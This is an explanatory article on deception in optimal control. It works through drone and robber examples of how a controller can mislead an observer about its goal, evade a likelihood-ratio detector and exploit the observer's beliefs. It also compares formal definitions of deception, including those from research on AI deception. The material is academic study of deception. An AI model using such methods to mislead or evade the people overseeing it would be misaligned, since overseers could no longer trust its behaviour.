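# Deception in Optimal Control: How a Controller Can Mislead an Adversary About Its Objective

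## What is optimal control, and why would a controller mislead anyone?

Optimal control is the study of how to choose a system's actions over time to optimise some measure of performance, such as fuel burned or time taken. The textbook problem has one decision-maker and nobody observing it. Deception becomes relevant when an adversary watches the system, infers its goal and uses that inference to interfere. A controller that takes this into account may accept a longer route or a clumsier manoeuvre because it leads the adversary to a wrong conclusion. Engineers had mostly formalised such deception separately for each application, for instance in network security and pursuit problems. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) proposed a general mathematical framework for it.

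Suppose a delivery drone carries medical supplies from a warehouse to one of two depots, one at a harbour and one beside a hospital. An attacker can follow the whole flight on radar and has enough people to ambush one depot. The attacker knows where both depots are, but not which one the drone is heading for. If the drone takes the shortest route to the hospital depot, it reveals its destination early, and the attacker has the rest of the flight to get into position.

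### The drone as a control problem

The *state* is the set of facts about the drone that affect what happens next, such as its position and perhaps its battery charge. An *action* is a choice the controller makes at each moment, such as flying one block north. The *dynamics* determine which state follows from a given state and action, though wind may mean they give only the probability of each possible next state. A *reward* is a number attached to each state and action, high for reaching the right depot and low for wasting charge. Control engineers usually use costs instead, and a reward is just a negative cost (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

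The states, actions and transition probabilities make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Ornik and Topcu write it as $(S, A, P)$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The *agent*, here the drone and its controller, needs the policy with the highest expected total reward. The *nominal policy* is the one that would be best if nobody were watching.

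Comparing every policy with every other would take far too long even on a small map. *Dynamic programming* avoids this by starting at the end. Suppose the drone can reach its depot by a northern or a southern waypoint. The northern one is 2 minutes away, but a crosswind beyond it makes the remaining leg last 3 minutes half the time and 7 minutes the other half, so 5 on average. The southern waypoint is 4 minutes away, with a calm 2-minute leg after it. Write down the remaining time at each waypoint first: 5 minutes in the north, 2 in the south. Now the choice at the warehouse is easy. North costs 2 + 5 = 7 minutes, south costs 4 + 2 = 6, and the best policy goes south although its first leg is twice as long. The general rule is the Bellman equation,

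$$V(s) = \min_a \big\{\, c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \,\big\},$$

where $V(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onward, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ is the next state.

Storing a value for every state quickly becomes impossible as the description of the state grows more detailed. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses this problem, known as the curse of dimensionality. Deception makes it worse because the best action then depends on what the observer believes as well as on where the drone is, so the controller has to solve for every combination of position and belief.

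*Linear-quadratic (LQ) control* problems are much easier to solve. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$, and the cost is the sum of a quadratic penalty $s^\top Q s$ for being away from the target and another, $a^\top R a$, for the effort of getting back. The best action is then always proportional to the deviation, and the lowest remaining cost is also quadratic, $s^\top P s$. Solving the problem therefore means finding the matrix $P$, which can be done with the Riccati equation. UW CTRL's *Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a chapter of a University of Washington course book, derives the equation step by step. At the final moment, $P$ equals the penalty on the final state, and each application of the equation gives $P$ for the moment before. The controller can do these calculations before take-off, so in flight it only has to multiply the measured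 deviation by a stored number.

With every coefficient set to 1, including the final penalty, the last correction of the flight should cancel half of the deviation. The correction before it should cancel 0.6 of the deviation at that point, and further back the fraction settles at about 0.618. So a drone 10 metres off its line in mid-flight steers back about 6.2 metres. It corrects less near the end because any remaining deviation will be penalised at fewer moments.

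Such regular behaviour can reveal the controller's objective. An observer who knows how the drone responds to its controls and measures a steady correction of 0.618 can work backwards to find that the controller weighs deviation and effort equally. This kind of leak is the starting point for *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which lists drones, smart grids and satellites among the systems that use LQ control and points out that such control may reveal cost functions or target states to an adversary.

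### What the observer does not know

An attacker with a perfect radar picture can still be unsure what the controller is trying to do. In Ornik and Topcu's model, the adversary sees every state and action and knows the MDP as well as the agent does, but it doesn't know the agent's intentions. Most work on the subject assumes this information asymmetry, in which the adversary sees all of the agent's movement but can't directly observe its *objective*.

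An agent can also hide its position or capabilities. In a second example from Ornik and Topcu, the adversary knows the goal but may lose track of the agent's position. The agent moves on a grid of 25 squares and can use camouflage for a penalty, though the camouflage fails one time in ten. Its best policy is to sit on the goal under camouflage until the adversary finds it, walk away in plain view so that the adversary follows, and then return camouflaged. As an example of hiding a capability, if the attacker does not know the drone's top speed, a drone that flies slowly at first and then speeds up may arrive before the ambush is ready.

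An observer who does not know the objective holds a *belief* about it, which may be a single guess or a probability for each candidate. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update the probabilities. Suppose past deliveries suggest a 0.6 chance that the drone is heading for the harbour and 0.4 for the hospital. These starting figures are the *prior*. At the first junction the drone turns north. The attacker reckons that a hospital flight turns north there 90% of the time and a harbour flight 30% of the time. Multiply each prior by the matching percentage:

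- hospital: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- harbour: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

Dividing by the total of 0.54 gives a new belief of two thirds for the hospital and one third for the harbour, so a single turn has made the hospital more likely than the harbour.

This calculation is weak because its two percentages are assumptions about the drone's policy. A controller that knows them can deliberately send a harbour flight north, and the attacker will then do the calculation correctly but guard the wrong depot.

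### When both sides choose

An attacker who suspects this will plan around it, which turns the problem into a game. In a simpler version with no secret destination, both sides know the drone is going to the hospital. The drone can fly a short corridor in 10 minutes or a long one in 14. The attacker can jam one corridor, which adds 12 minutes to a flight through it. The attacker gains exactly what the drone loses, so the game is *zero-sum*.

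A drone that always takes the short corridor will meet the jammer there and need 22 minutes. If it always takes the long one, it will need 26. If the controller tosses a fair coin before each flight, the expected time is 18 minutes whichever corridor the attacker jams. Choosing by fixed probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. The attacker's best reply is also mixed. It jams the short corridor two times in three, which makes the drone's expected time 18 minutes on either route. These strategies form an *equilibrium* because neither side can improve by changing its own strategy alone. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* states that, in general, each player's randomizing in a mixed equilibrium makes the other indifferent among the options it is mixing.

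When the destination is secret, the attacker no longer knows which game is being played, so ordinary equilibrium analysis can't be applied. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi got around this by adding an opening lottery, in which Nature draws the agent's private information, called its *type* ("heading for the hospital", say). The agent sees the result and the observer does not, but both know the odds of the draw, which are called the *common prior*. Harsanyi's theory covers uncertainty about payoffs and about which strategies a player has available, so a type can represent a hidden objective or a hidden capability.

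The usual solution for games that unfold over time is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Each side's strategy must be the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule applied to the strategy the other side actually uses. The second requirement corrects the flaw in the attacker's earlier calculation, because in equilibrium the attacker's percentages for a northward turn include the harbour flights that turn north as a ruse.

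### Three models of the observer

Whether deception benefits an agent depends heavily on the observer. If the observer uses a fixed learning rule, the agent can exploit it repeatedly. If the observer uses a statistical test, the agent can distort its movement only so far before it gets caught. A strategic observer has already allowed for the possibility of deception.

Ornik and Topcu use the fixed rule. In their main example, there are three candidate goals and the adversary holds one guess at a time. At each step it keeps the guess with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches to a candidate that the agent's last move brought closer, if there is one. The agent earns 10 for each step spent at its true goal while the guess is wrong and loses 10 for each step there while the guess is right. This is a *belief-induced reward*, meaning that it depends on the adversary's belief. Going straight to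 the goal and staying there averages −10 per step in the long run, while the best deceptive policy averages about 3.9. The difference is large, but the adversary in this example has no memory, so the same feint works every time, and the agent knows the adversary's learning rule and current guess exactly.

Kim and colleagues assume a more suspicious observer, who tests whether the movement is deceptive before drawing conclusions from it. The observer knows what the deceptive pattern would look like, and after each step it computes the ratio of the trajectory's probability under that pattern to its probability under honest control. With error rates of 1%, it declares deception if the ratio reaches 99, trusts what it sees if the ratio falls to 1/99, and otherwise keeps watching. In their simulated example, a weak distortion had less than a 2% chance of detection at any given step, while distortion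 five times as intense pushed the ratio over the threshold. Any distortion made the agent perform its own task less well. The simulations do not measure how wrong the observer's later inferences become, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work, so the benefit of deception is still partly unknown. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had earlier used the same kind of test in a continuous-time model where the observer sees only part of the state.

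The observer in Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues' *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) expects deception and plans for it. An agent travels to one of two goals while the observer divides defensive resources between them, and the two play a zero-sum game with a common prior. (The paper calls the moving player the Attacker and the observer the Defender, the reverse of the drone story.) With the same prior as before, 0.6 and 0.4, both types of agent begin along a shared path in equilibrium. The less likely type always stays on it, while the likelier type stays with probability two thirds and otherwise turns off early towards its own goal. The probability that the agent is the likelier type and stays is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the corresponding probability for the less likely type is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. An observer who sees the agent still on the shared path therefore considers both goals equally likely.

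The gains from this are smaller and less evenly spread than the fixed-rule example suggests. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the likelier type does no better than it would if the observer knew its goal from the start. Only the less likely type, which is the hospital flight in the drone story, can gain, by travelling for a while as the likelier type would. On some maps even the less likely type does best to head straight for its goal, because the routes to the two goals separate too soon.

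## What does it mean, formally, for a controller to deceive?

Ornik and Topcu start with a controller that nobody is watching and then add the adversary. The unwatched controller has a *nominal reward* $R(s,a,t)$, which depends on the state, the action and the time. The nominal policy maximises its expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,t)\Big].$$

For a drone bound for the hospital depot, $R$ might be 10 on arrival, minus a small charge for every block flown.

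### Adding the adversary

The adversary has a belief about the agent, and that belief affects the agent's reward. The belief at time $t$, written $B_t$, is an element of a set $\mathcal{B}$ called the *belief space*. Ornik and Topcu leave the choice of $\mathcal{B}$ open. It can be the set of candidate depots, if the attacker always commits to one guess, or the set of all probability distributions over them. The belief need not concern the agent's goal, since they count any property of the agent that matters to the adversary, such as the agent's next action, as an "intention". In their camouflage example, the beliefs are positions on the grid.

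The belief-induced reward $L(s,B,a,t)$ replaces $R$, so the controller's earnings depend on what the adversary believes. For the drone, $L$ could be 10 at the hospital while the attacker guesses the harbour, and −10 there while the attacker guesses the hospital. The −10 represents the whole ambush, since the model has no attackers moving around the map.

$L$ does not have to resemble $R$. Ornik and Topcu mention the simple form $L = R + H(B)$, where $H$ depends only on the belief, but this would not fit the ambush, which hurts the drone only at the depot. Whoever uses the framework has to choose $L$, which means deciding how much a wrong guess is worth, before using the mathematics to find the best deception. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023), which adapts the framework for agents that learn by trial and error, also notes that $L$ is abstract until somebody decides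 how to trade deception against reward.

The last component is the *belief dynamics*, the rule by which the adversary's belief changes. In its most general form, the probability that the next belief is $B'$ is $f(h_t, B_0, t, B')$, where $h_t$ is the full record of the agent's states and actions so far and $B_0$ is the adversary's initial belief.

### Planning over positions and beliefs together

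Suppose the rule is *memoryless*, so that the next belief depends only on the current state, belief and action. The optimal deception problem for an MDP is then to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t,B_t,a_t)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}=s')=P(s_t,a_t,s'), \qquad \mathbb{P}(B_{t+1}=B')=f(s_t,B_t,a_t,B').$$

This is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs $(s,B)$ in $S\times\mathcal{B}$. If $S$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are finite, standard dynamic programming solves it, and the best action depends only on the current pair and the time left.

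For example, the drone is flying to the hospital, and the attacker holds one guess about its destination. On arrival, the drone receives a reward of 10 if the attacker is guessing the harbour and −10 if the attacker is guessing the hospital. From the last junction, the drone can fly straight in for a penalty of 1 or swing towards the harbour first for a penalty of 4. If the attacker is guessing the harbour, they correct the guess one time in ten when the drone flies straight, and never when it swings. If the attacker is guessing the hospital, they keep that guess when the drone flies straight, but switch to the harbour eight times in ten when it swings.

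| Attacker's guess at the junction | Fly straight in | Swing first |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = **7** | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Hospital | −10 − 1 = −11 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 4 = **2** |

The drone should swing only if the attacker has guessed right. The table also shows that a wrong guess at the junction is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the controller, which can use this value to choose its route earlier in the flight. Suppose the direct route from the warehouse to the junction lowers the payoff by 1 and the attacker then guesses the harbour with probability 0.4, while a roundabout route lowers the payoff by 3 and raises the probability to 0.9. The detour loses 2 more but gains an average of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it is worth taking. The whole plan has an average payoff of 3.5, compared with −4.8 for the nominal policy, which takes the direct route and flies straight in whatever the attacker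 guesses.

All this relies on the attacker's rule using nothing older than the current guess. On a map of 100 squares with two depots, the controller then has 200 pairs of square and guess to evaluate. If the guess depends on the whole flight, for example on whether the drone has ever doubled back, the same square and guess can lead to different futures, and the controller has to plan for each history separately. With five possible moves per step, there are up to 9.8 million histories after 10 steps and about 95 trillion after 20. A limited memory adds far fewer combinations. If the attacker only counts how often the drone has fooled it, up to five times, the controller has to plan over 100 × 2 × 6 = 1,200 combinations.

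Bayes' rule is memoryless, because the new probabilities depend only on the old ones and the latest move. But the belief can be any probability between 0 and 1, and different flights usually lead to different probabilities, so the number of pairs can grow almost as fast as the number of histories. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), study a close relative of Ornik and Topcu's model called the *observer-aware MDP*, in which the reward also depends on what the observer presumably believes. They prove that with a Bayesian observer, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

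In their experiments, an exact search could not solve some tasks within its limit of 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes. A sampling method called UCT, which simulates possible futures, improved on the ordinary policy in every task but one, where the ordinary policy was already optimal. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) later replaced the continuous range of beliefs with a grid and proved guarantees for the resulting algorithms. Exact solutions are therefore hard to compute when the observer is Bayesian, but good approximate policies can still be found.

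### What the definition lets in

Ornik and Topcu define deception as any use of information about $L$ and the belief dynamics to design a better policy, so the solution to the problem above is the *optimal deceptive policy*.

Under this definition, whether a controller is deceiving depends on how it arrived at its policy. Two drones might fly the same southern loop, one to mislead the attacker and the other to avoid a storm, and only the first would be deceiving. A controller may also take the attacker fully into account and find that flying straight is still best. Read literally, the definition could make that straight flight deceptive, although Ornik and Topcu's illustration describes an agent that does more than take the most direct path.

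Deception also doesn't require anyone to believe something false. A drone that turns inside a cloud, so that the attacker learns nothing, exploits the belief dynamics just as a drone that feints does. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise counts a policy as "equivocal" deception if it makes the true goal and a decoy look equally likely.

Ornik and Topcu's formula also seems to cover honest signalling. Miura and Zilberstein describe a self-driving car that slows down well before a crossing so that a waiting pedestrian can see it will stop. The car uses what it knows about the pedestrian's beliefs, and it receives more reward when those beliefs are right. Ornik and Topcu would presumably not call this deception, since they are writing about adversaries, but their formula puts no restriction on $L$ that would exclude it. In Miura and Zilberstein's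 model, the two kinds of behaviour differ only in the reward. The agent makes its intentions clear if the reward rises with belief in its true goal, and deceives if it rises with belief in a false one.

This breadth is not a problem for someone who wants to compute a policy, because the same algorithms serve both purposes, but it is a weakness for anyone who wants to forbid or measure deception. Some control theorists use a stricter definition. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2025) describes deception as using privileged information to give "victims" false beliefs while keeping them oblivious.

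### Stricter definitions

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Intention here is defined by a counterfactual test and requires no inner mental life. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the test with a small game. A player who is probably strong, but may be weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The player always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would be content to follow the honest policy and retreat when weak. The player therefore bluffs to prevent the attack, and in that sense intends to prevent it.

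Harm is the criterion for Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*. Their example is a seller who tells a buyer about some features of a house, after which the buyer decides whether to book a viewing. They measure deception by the listener's *regret*:

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from acting on prior beliefs}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward after the communication}].$$

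The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. A true but misleading remark can therefore be deceptive, while a false remark that leads the buyer to a better decision is not. The reward can be a practical outcome, the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs, or a mixture of the two.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in a set of house sales, nutrition consultations and chats between colleagues. In all three settings, the ratings correlated more strongly with lost accuracy than with lost practical reward. The correlations in the house sales were 0.67 and 0.34, respectively. A learned combination of the two measures reached 0.70 in the house sales but only 0.37 in the nutrition consultations. People seem to judge deception largely by its effect on beliefs, though none of these formulas matches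 their judgement very well.

The economist Joel Sobel compares a message with what the sender could have conveyed instead. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020), $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ stands for the receiver's beliefs after message $m$. When the truth is $\theta$, the message $m$ is deceptive if the sender had another message $n$, one that gives the truth some probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p<1,\quad \rho(\theta)=0.$$

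Here $\rho$ is some belief distribution that assigns the truth zero probability. After $m$, the receiver's beliefs are a mixture of $\rho$ and the beliefs that $n$ would have produced. The condition does not depend on motive or harm, and Sobel applies the idea to actions as well as statements.

### The same drone under each definition

In the earlier junction example, the attacker updates by Bayes' rule, and a northward turn raises the hospital's probability from 0.4 to 0.67. If the only alternative is south, a southward turn lowers it to 0.09. The attacker ambushes the more likely depot and earns 1 if it chose correctly and 0 if not. In the last row of the table, the observers are hospital staff who hold the same beliefs but want to help.

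| What the drone does | Ornik and Topcu | Ward and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues (practical reward) | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour flight turns north to draw the ambush away | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Hospital flight turns south to keep the ambush at the harbour | Deceptive | Deceptive | Neutral | Deceptive |
| Hospital flight turns inside a cloud to stay unseen | Deceptive | Probably deceptive | Neutral | Deceptive |
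| Hospital flight turns south only to avoid a storm | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Neutral | Deceptive |
| Hospital flight makes a detour north so that staff clear the landing pad | Deceptive, read literally | Not deceptive | Altruistic | Not deceptive |

The two feints in the first rows use the same trick but differ in regret. Without any information, the attacker would have gone to the harbour. The harbour flight lures it away from the right depot, so it loses 1 compared with acting on its prior. The hospital flight keeps it at the wrong depot, so it loses nothing. Measured by accuracy, the hospital flight still counts as deception, because it lowers the attacker's belief in the hospital from 0.4 to 0.09.

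Sobel compares the belief after the southward turn with the 0.67 that a northward turn would have produced. The belief after the southward turn is a mixture of 13% of the belief after a northward turn and 87% certainty about the harbour, which fits the formula exactly. Under Sobel's definition, when there are only two possible truths, a deceptive message that changes the receiver's best reply always leaves the receiver worse off than the more informative message would have. In *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2024), a talk on a family of such definitions, Sobel aims to match each one to the preferences for which deception and harm coincide.

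Whether the drone deceives in the cloud example depends on the point of comparison. The attacker's belief stays at 0.4, so there is no regret, but Sobel counts this as deception because the drone could have revealed more. Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline, partly because a sender might then have no way to avoid deceiving. For Ward and colleagues, the answer depends on what a belief is. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* notes that their definitions refer only to behaviour, and an attacker waiting at the harbour is behaving as if the drone were going there. If the attacker had split its people evenly between the depots, it would be hard to name the false belief. Philosophers also disagree about such cases, and some accept preventing a true belief as deception, according to the review of definitions by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating & Reducing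 Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*.

The storm case looks like a mistake in Sobel's column. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but the formal condition doesn't include the pilot's reasons. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) leave intention out on purpose, to avoid having to attribute intentions to a model. *AI Deception*, their survey of deception by AI systems, counts a signal as deceptive if it produces a misaligned belief, the receiver responds rationally to that belief, and the sender benefits. The storm detour would pass this test too if it sent the ambush to the wrong depot.

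Only Ornik and Topcu's definition counts the landing-pad detour as deception. Sobel calls it a *charade*, because the drone burns charge that it would have saved if the staff already knew where it was going. A charade that also deceives is a *bluff*. Adding Sobel's condition to Ornik and Topcu's definition would exclude honest signalling but keep the feints and the cloud, which is probably close to what most readers of the control literature mean by deception.

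### Earlier models, and an observer that cannot act

Game theorists had studied deception long before 2018. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, describe it as misleading an opponent about the state of the game so that the opponent's choice helps the deceiver. In their example, a defender deceives an attacker. The defender divides three units between two targets and may leave one unit uncamouflaged. The attacker consults its sensors before striking. Its cost is 0 at an undefended target and 1 at a target with all three units.

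Suppose the cost is 0.4 with one unit present and 0.8 with two. Without sensors, the attacker's expected cost is 0.6 when both sides play well. Sensors that detect each unit half the time, camouflaged or not, lower it to 0.55. But if they detect displayed units 90% of the time and camouflaged ones only 30%, the cost returns to 0.6, because the defender can mix misleading displays with full camouflage until the readings are useless. If the defender controls the readings completely, the cost is still 0.6, because a rational attacker can ignore them.

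The defender in this game places its units once and the attacker strikes once. Ornik and Topcu wanted to model an agent that deceives while it moves through a space over time, pursuing its objective. They found earlier multi-stage models a poor fit. In R. Singh's 2006 dissertation on warfare games, both players move, and deception means exploiting the opponent's ignorance of the state. Ornik and Topcu's adversary can see the state. *A Theory of Deception* (2010), by the economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, looks for an equilibrium between players who may deceive each other, but its players have no physical space to move through.

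Ornik and Topcu's adversary has no goal and makes no choices. Its belief follows a predetermined rule, and it influences the problem only through $L$. They accept that this is less general than a two-player game, but use it because an agent that knows exactly how the adversary will react has an optimal policy that can be worked out. Against an opponent who chooses, the best policy depends on what the opponent does, which itself depends on the policy. Miura and Zilberstein make the same simplification explicit by giving their observer a single action, doing nothing. This helps them avoid a more general and far harder model to solve, in which agents reason about each other's reasoning.

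A passive observer can still suspect deception. Miura and Zilberstein point out that most methods for inferring goals assume the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. An observer who expects tricks might take a trip towards one depot as evidence for the other, and the modeller can write that inference into the belief rule. But the rule has to be fixed before the controller optimises against it, so the observer cannot change it in response to the controller's policy. Hespanha and colleagues' attacker can stop trusting its sensors once the defender has too much control over them, while Ornik and Topcu's adversary keeps following its belief rule. The reward Ornik and Topcu calculate for a deceptive policy may therefore be too high against an opponent who would have stopped trusting its observations.

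## What does the optimal deceiver do, and what does it lose by not knowing its adversary?

Ornik and Topcu's main example is a simulated robbery in which the candidate goals are three banks. The agent is a robber who moves one square at a time on a grid or stays put, and the adversary is the cops, who hold a single guess about which bank is the target. The robber gains or loses 10 for each step at the target bank, depending on the cops' guess, and gets 0 for steps anywhere else.

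After each move by the robber, the cops reconsider their guess with probability $p = 0.1$. They choose with equal probability among the banks that the move brought closer and any bank the robber is standing on, so they will eventually identify the target if the robber waits at it. The robber knows this rule and can see the current guess.

### The robber's cycle

Ornik and Topcu plot the start of one run step by step. The robber takes 8 steps to reach its target bank and stays there, collecting 10 per step, until the cops correctly guess the target. It receives −10 for one step and leaves immediately, heading for another bank until the cops believe that one is the target. It then returns to the real target, and the cycle repeats.

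This policy averaged about 3.9 per step over 100 runs of 2,000 steps. The nominal policy's −10 is the worst long-run average possible in this model, so comparing the two makes deception look especially good. A robber who never went near the bank would average 0, and one whom nobody was watching would average close to 10. Deception therefore does better than avoiding the bank and gets about two fifths of the unobserved reward.

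### When is it worth staying at the bank?

Suppose the cops are guessing wrong and the robber is considering one more step at the bank. A simplified calculation, which Ornik and Topcu do not make, gives the expected reward for that step. Write $L^+$ for the reward while the cops are wrong and $L^-$ for the (negative) reward once they are right. The expected reward is

$$(1-p)L^+ + pL^-,$$

which is positive only if

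$$p < \frac{L^+}{L^+ - L^-}.$$

With rewards of 10 and −10, the limit is one half. At $p = 0.1$, another step earns 8 on average, so the robber should stay. If the reward for discovery were −90 instead of −10, the limit would fall to 0.1 and the robber would gain nothing on average by staying.

This looks only one step ahead and ignores the time that the robber loses after discovery. Suppose the robber spends $d$ steps away from the bank between visits. A visit lasts $1/p$ steps on average, and only the last of them is costly, so the average reward over the whole cycle is roughly

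$$\frac{(1-p)L^+ + pL^-}{1 + pd}.$$

The numerator is unchanged, so time away reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss. An average of 3.9 corresponds to about 10.5 steps away per visit. That is plausible, because each step towards another bank changes the cops' mind with probability 0.1, so changing it takes ten steps on average. The robber spends about half its time at the bank and half persuading the cops that it wants a different one.

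A slow-learning adversary therefore helps the deceiver less than it might seem. If $p$ were 0.05, the robber could stay for 20 steps at a time but would also need about 20 steps to mislead the cops again, so the average would rise only from about 4 to about 4.5.

The limit of one half is not strict either. If the robber's step onto the target also brings another bank closer, the cops' rule splits the probability between the two banks, so the risk of discovery on that step is only $p/2$. A robber who takes such a step and leaves immediately can profit even if $p$ is somewhat above one half.

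### Forbidding visits to the decoys

Designers often want a controller to obey rules as well as collect rewards. Ornik and Topcu allow for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system must always, never or eventually do. They reran the robbery with two such rules. One barred the robber from both decoy banks, and the other only from the decoy at the top of the map.

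Banning visits to both decoys lowered the average reward substantially. Banning visits to one made almost no difference, because the robber used the other. Visits matter so much because, under the cops' rule, a robber standing on a decoy pulls their guess towards it at every step, whereas a robber standing next to it has no effect and has to keep moving to be convincing.

Ornik and Topcu conclude that a rule hurts the deceiver's performance to the extent that it interferes with the movements needed for deception. A ban on some distant square would have almost no effect. Policies that satisfy such rules are generally hard to compute, although they were easy to compute for these two rules.

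### What if the robber knows less?

So far the robber has known everything about the cops. Ornik and Topcu also consider an agent that does not know what the adversary currently believes, how it updates its beliefs, or how those beliefs affect the reward. They treat these cases separately, though an agent may well face several at once. In each simulation below, the true values were still $p = 0.1$ and a reward of 10.

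| What the robber does not know | The problem it has to solve | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is hidden | Ordinary MDP | About 3.9 |
| How fast the cops learn | Robust MDP | About 3.5 |
| What a successful step pays | Ordinary MDP with the lowest possible reward | About 3.5 |
| The cops' current guess | Mixed-observability MDP | Below 3.5, but far above the nominal policy |

### Not seeing the guess

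The robber always knows which square it is on, but if it can't see the cops' guess, part of the state is hidden. *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2009) calls this a *mixed-observability MDP*. It is a special case of the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In any POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and has to plan with probabilities.

Their example is an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 24 orientations. Without reliable sensors, the vehicle has to keep a probability for each of 12,000 combinations. With a pressure sensor and a gyroscope it knows its depth and orientation, and only 100 probabilities remain. The robber needs only three, one for each bank. It can update them with the cops' own rule $f$:

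$$\Pr\nolimits_{t+1}(B) = \sum_{B'} \Pr\nolimits_t(B')\, f(s_t, B', a_t, B).$$

Suppose the robber is certain that the cops have the wrong bank, and steps onto the target. The probability that they are still wrong is 0.9 on arrival and 0.81 one step later, and it falls below one half by the seventh step. A robber who can't see the cops' guess and looks only one step ahead should therefore leave after six steps, with an expected total of about 24, whereas one who can see it stays until discovery and makes about 80 per visit. Without seeing the guess, the robber sometimes leaves while the cops are still fooled and sometimes stays for several steps after they have caught on. The robber must also estimate when the cops have fallen for the next feint.

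The exact policy for this problem is generally hard to compute, so Ornik and Topcu used an approximation. The robber finds the best action for each guess the cops might have made, then picks one of these actions at random, weighted by how likely the robber thinks each guess is. If the robber thinks there is a 60% chance that the cops have the right bank, it acts on that assumption 60% of the time.

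Ornik and Topcu cite *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) for this method. Carr and colleagues recommend randomness as a partial substitute for memory. In one of their examples, a policy with neither reaches its target with probability two thirds. Adding randomness can bring this probability as close to 1 as desired, but only a policy with memory can make it exactly 1. They also note that whether any policy meets a given requirement is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

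The simulation probably overstates how much the robber loses through this ignorance. A robber at the bank can tell what the cops were guessing at the last step by noticing whether its reward was 10 or −10. It could then stay until discovery, as before, and would lack this information only while away from the bank. Ornik and Topcu point out that rewards carry this information, but their simulated robber doesn't use it. If it did, it would also have a reason to visit the bank just to learn the cops' guess.

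*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes on planning for the worst case, gives a minimal example of how much such information can be worth. One of two actions gives a reward of 1 every time and the other gives nothing, but the decision-maker does not know which is which. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, tossing a coin every time earns a total of 5 on average. A decision-maker who sees the first reward can stick to the right action from then on, which raises the average total to 9.5. The robber would gain less from such information, since the cops' guess keeps changing and the robber would have to keep checking it.

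If the cops' rule involved no chance and the robber knew their first guess, it could work out every later guess without seeing any of them. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, rely on a similar idea. They extend Miura and Zilberstein's model to observers who see only part of what the agent does, but they assume that the agent knows exactly what the observer has seen. Because the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the agent can then reconstruct the observer's belief. The assumption is reasonable if, for example, the observer is a person standing in a known place with a predictable view, but less so if the adversary has informants or hidden cameras.

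### Not knowing how fast the cops learn

A robber may be able to see the guess but not know how quickly it will change. In Ornik and Topcu's simulation, the robber knows only that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.2 and may be different at every step. It looks for the policy with the best worst case,

$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{f_0,\dots,f_{T-1}\in\mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t,B_t,a_t)\Big],$$

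where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of rules that the cops might be using. This is a *robust MDP*, an MDP whose transition probabilities are themselves uncertain.

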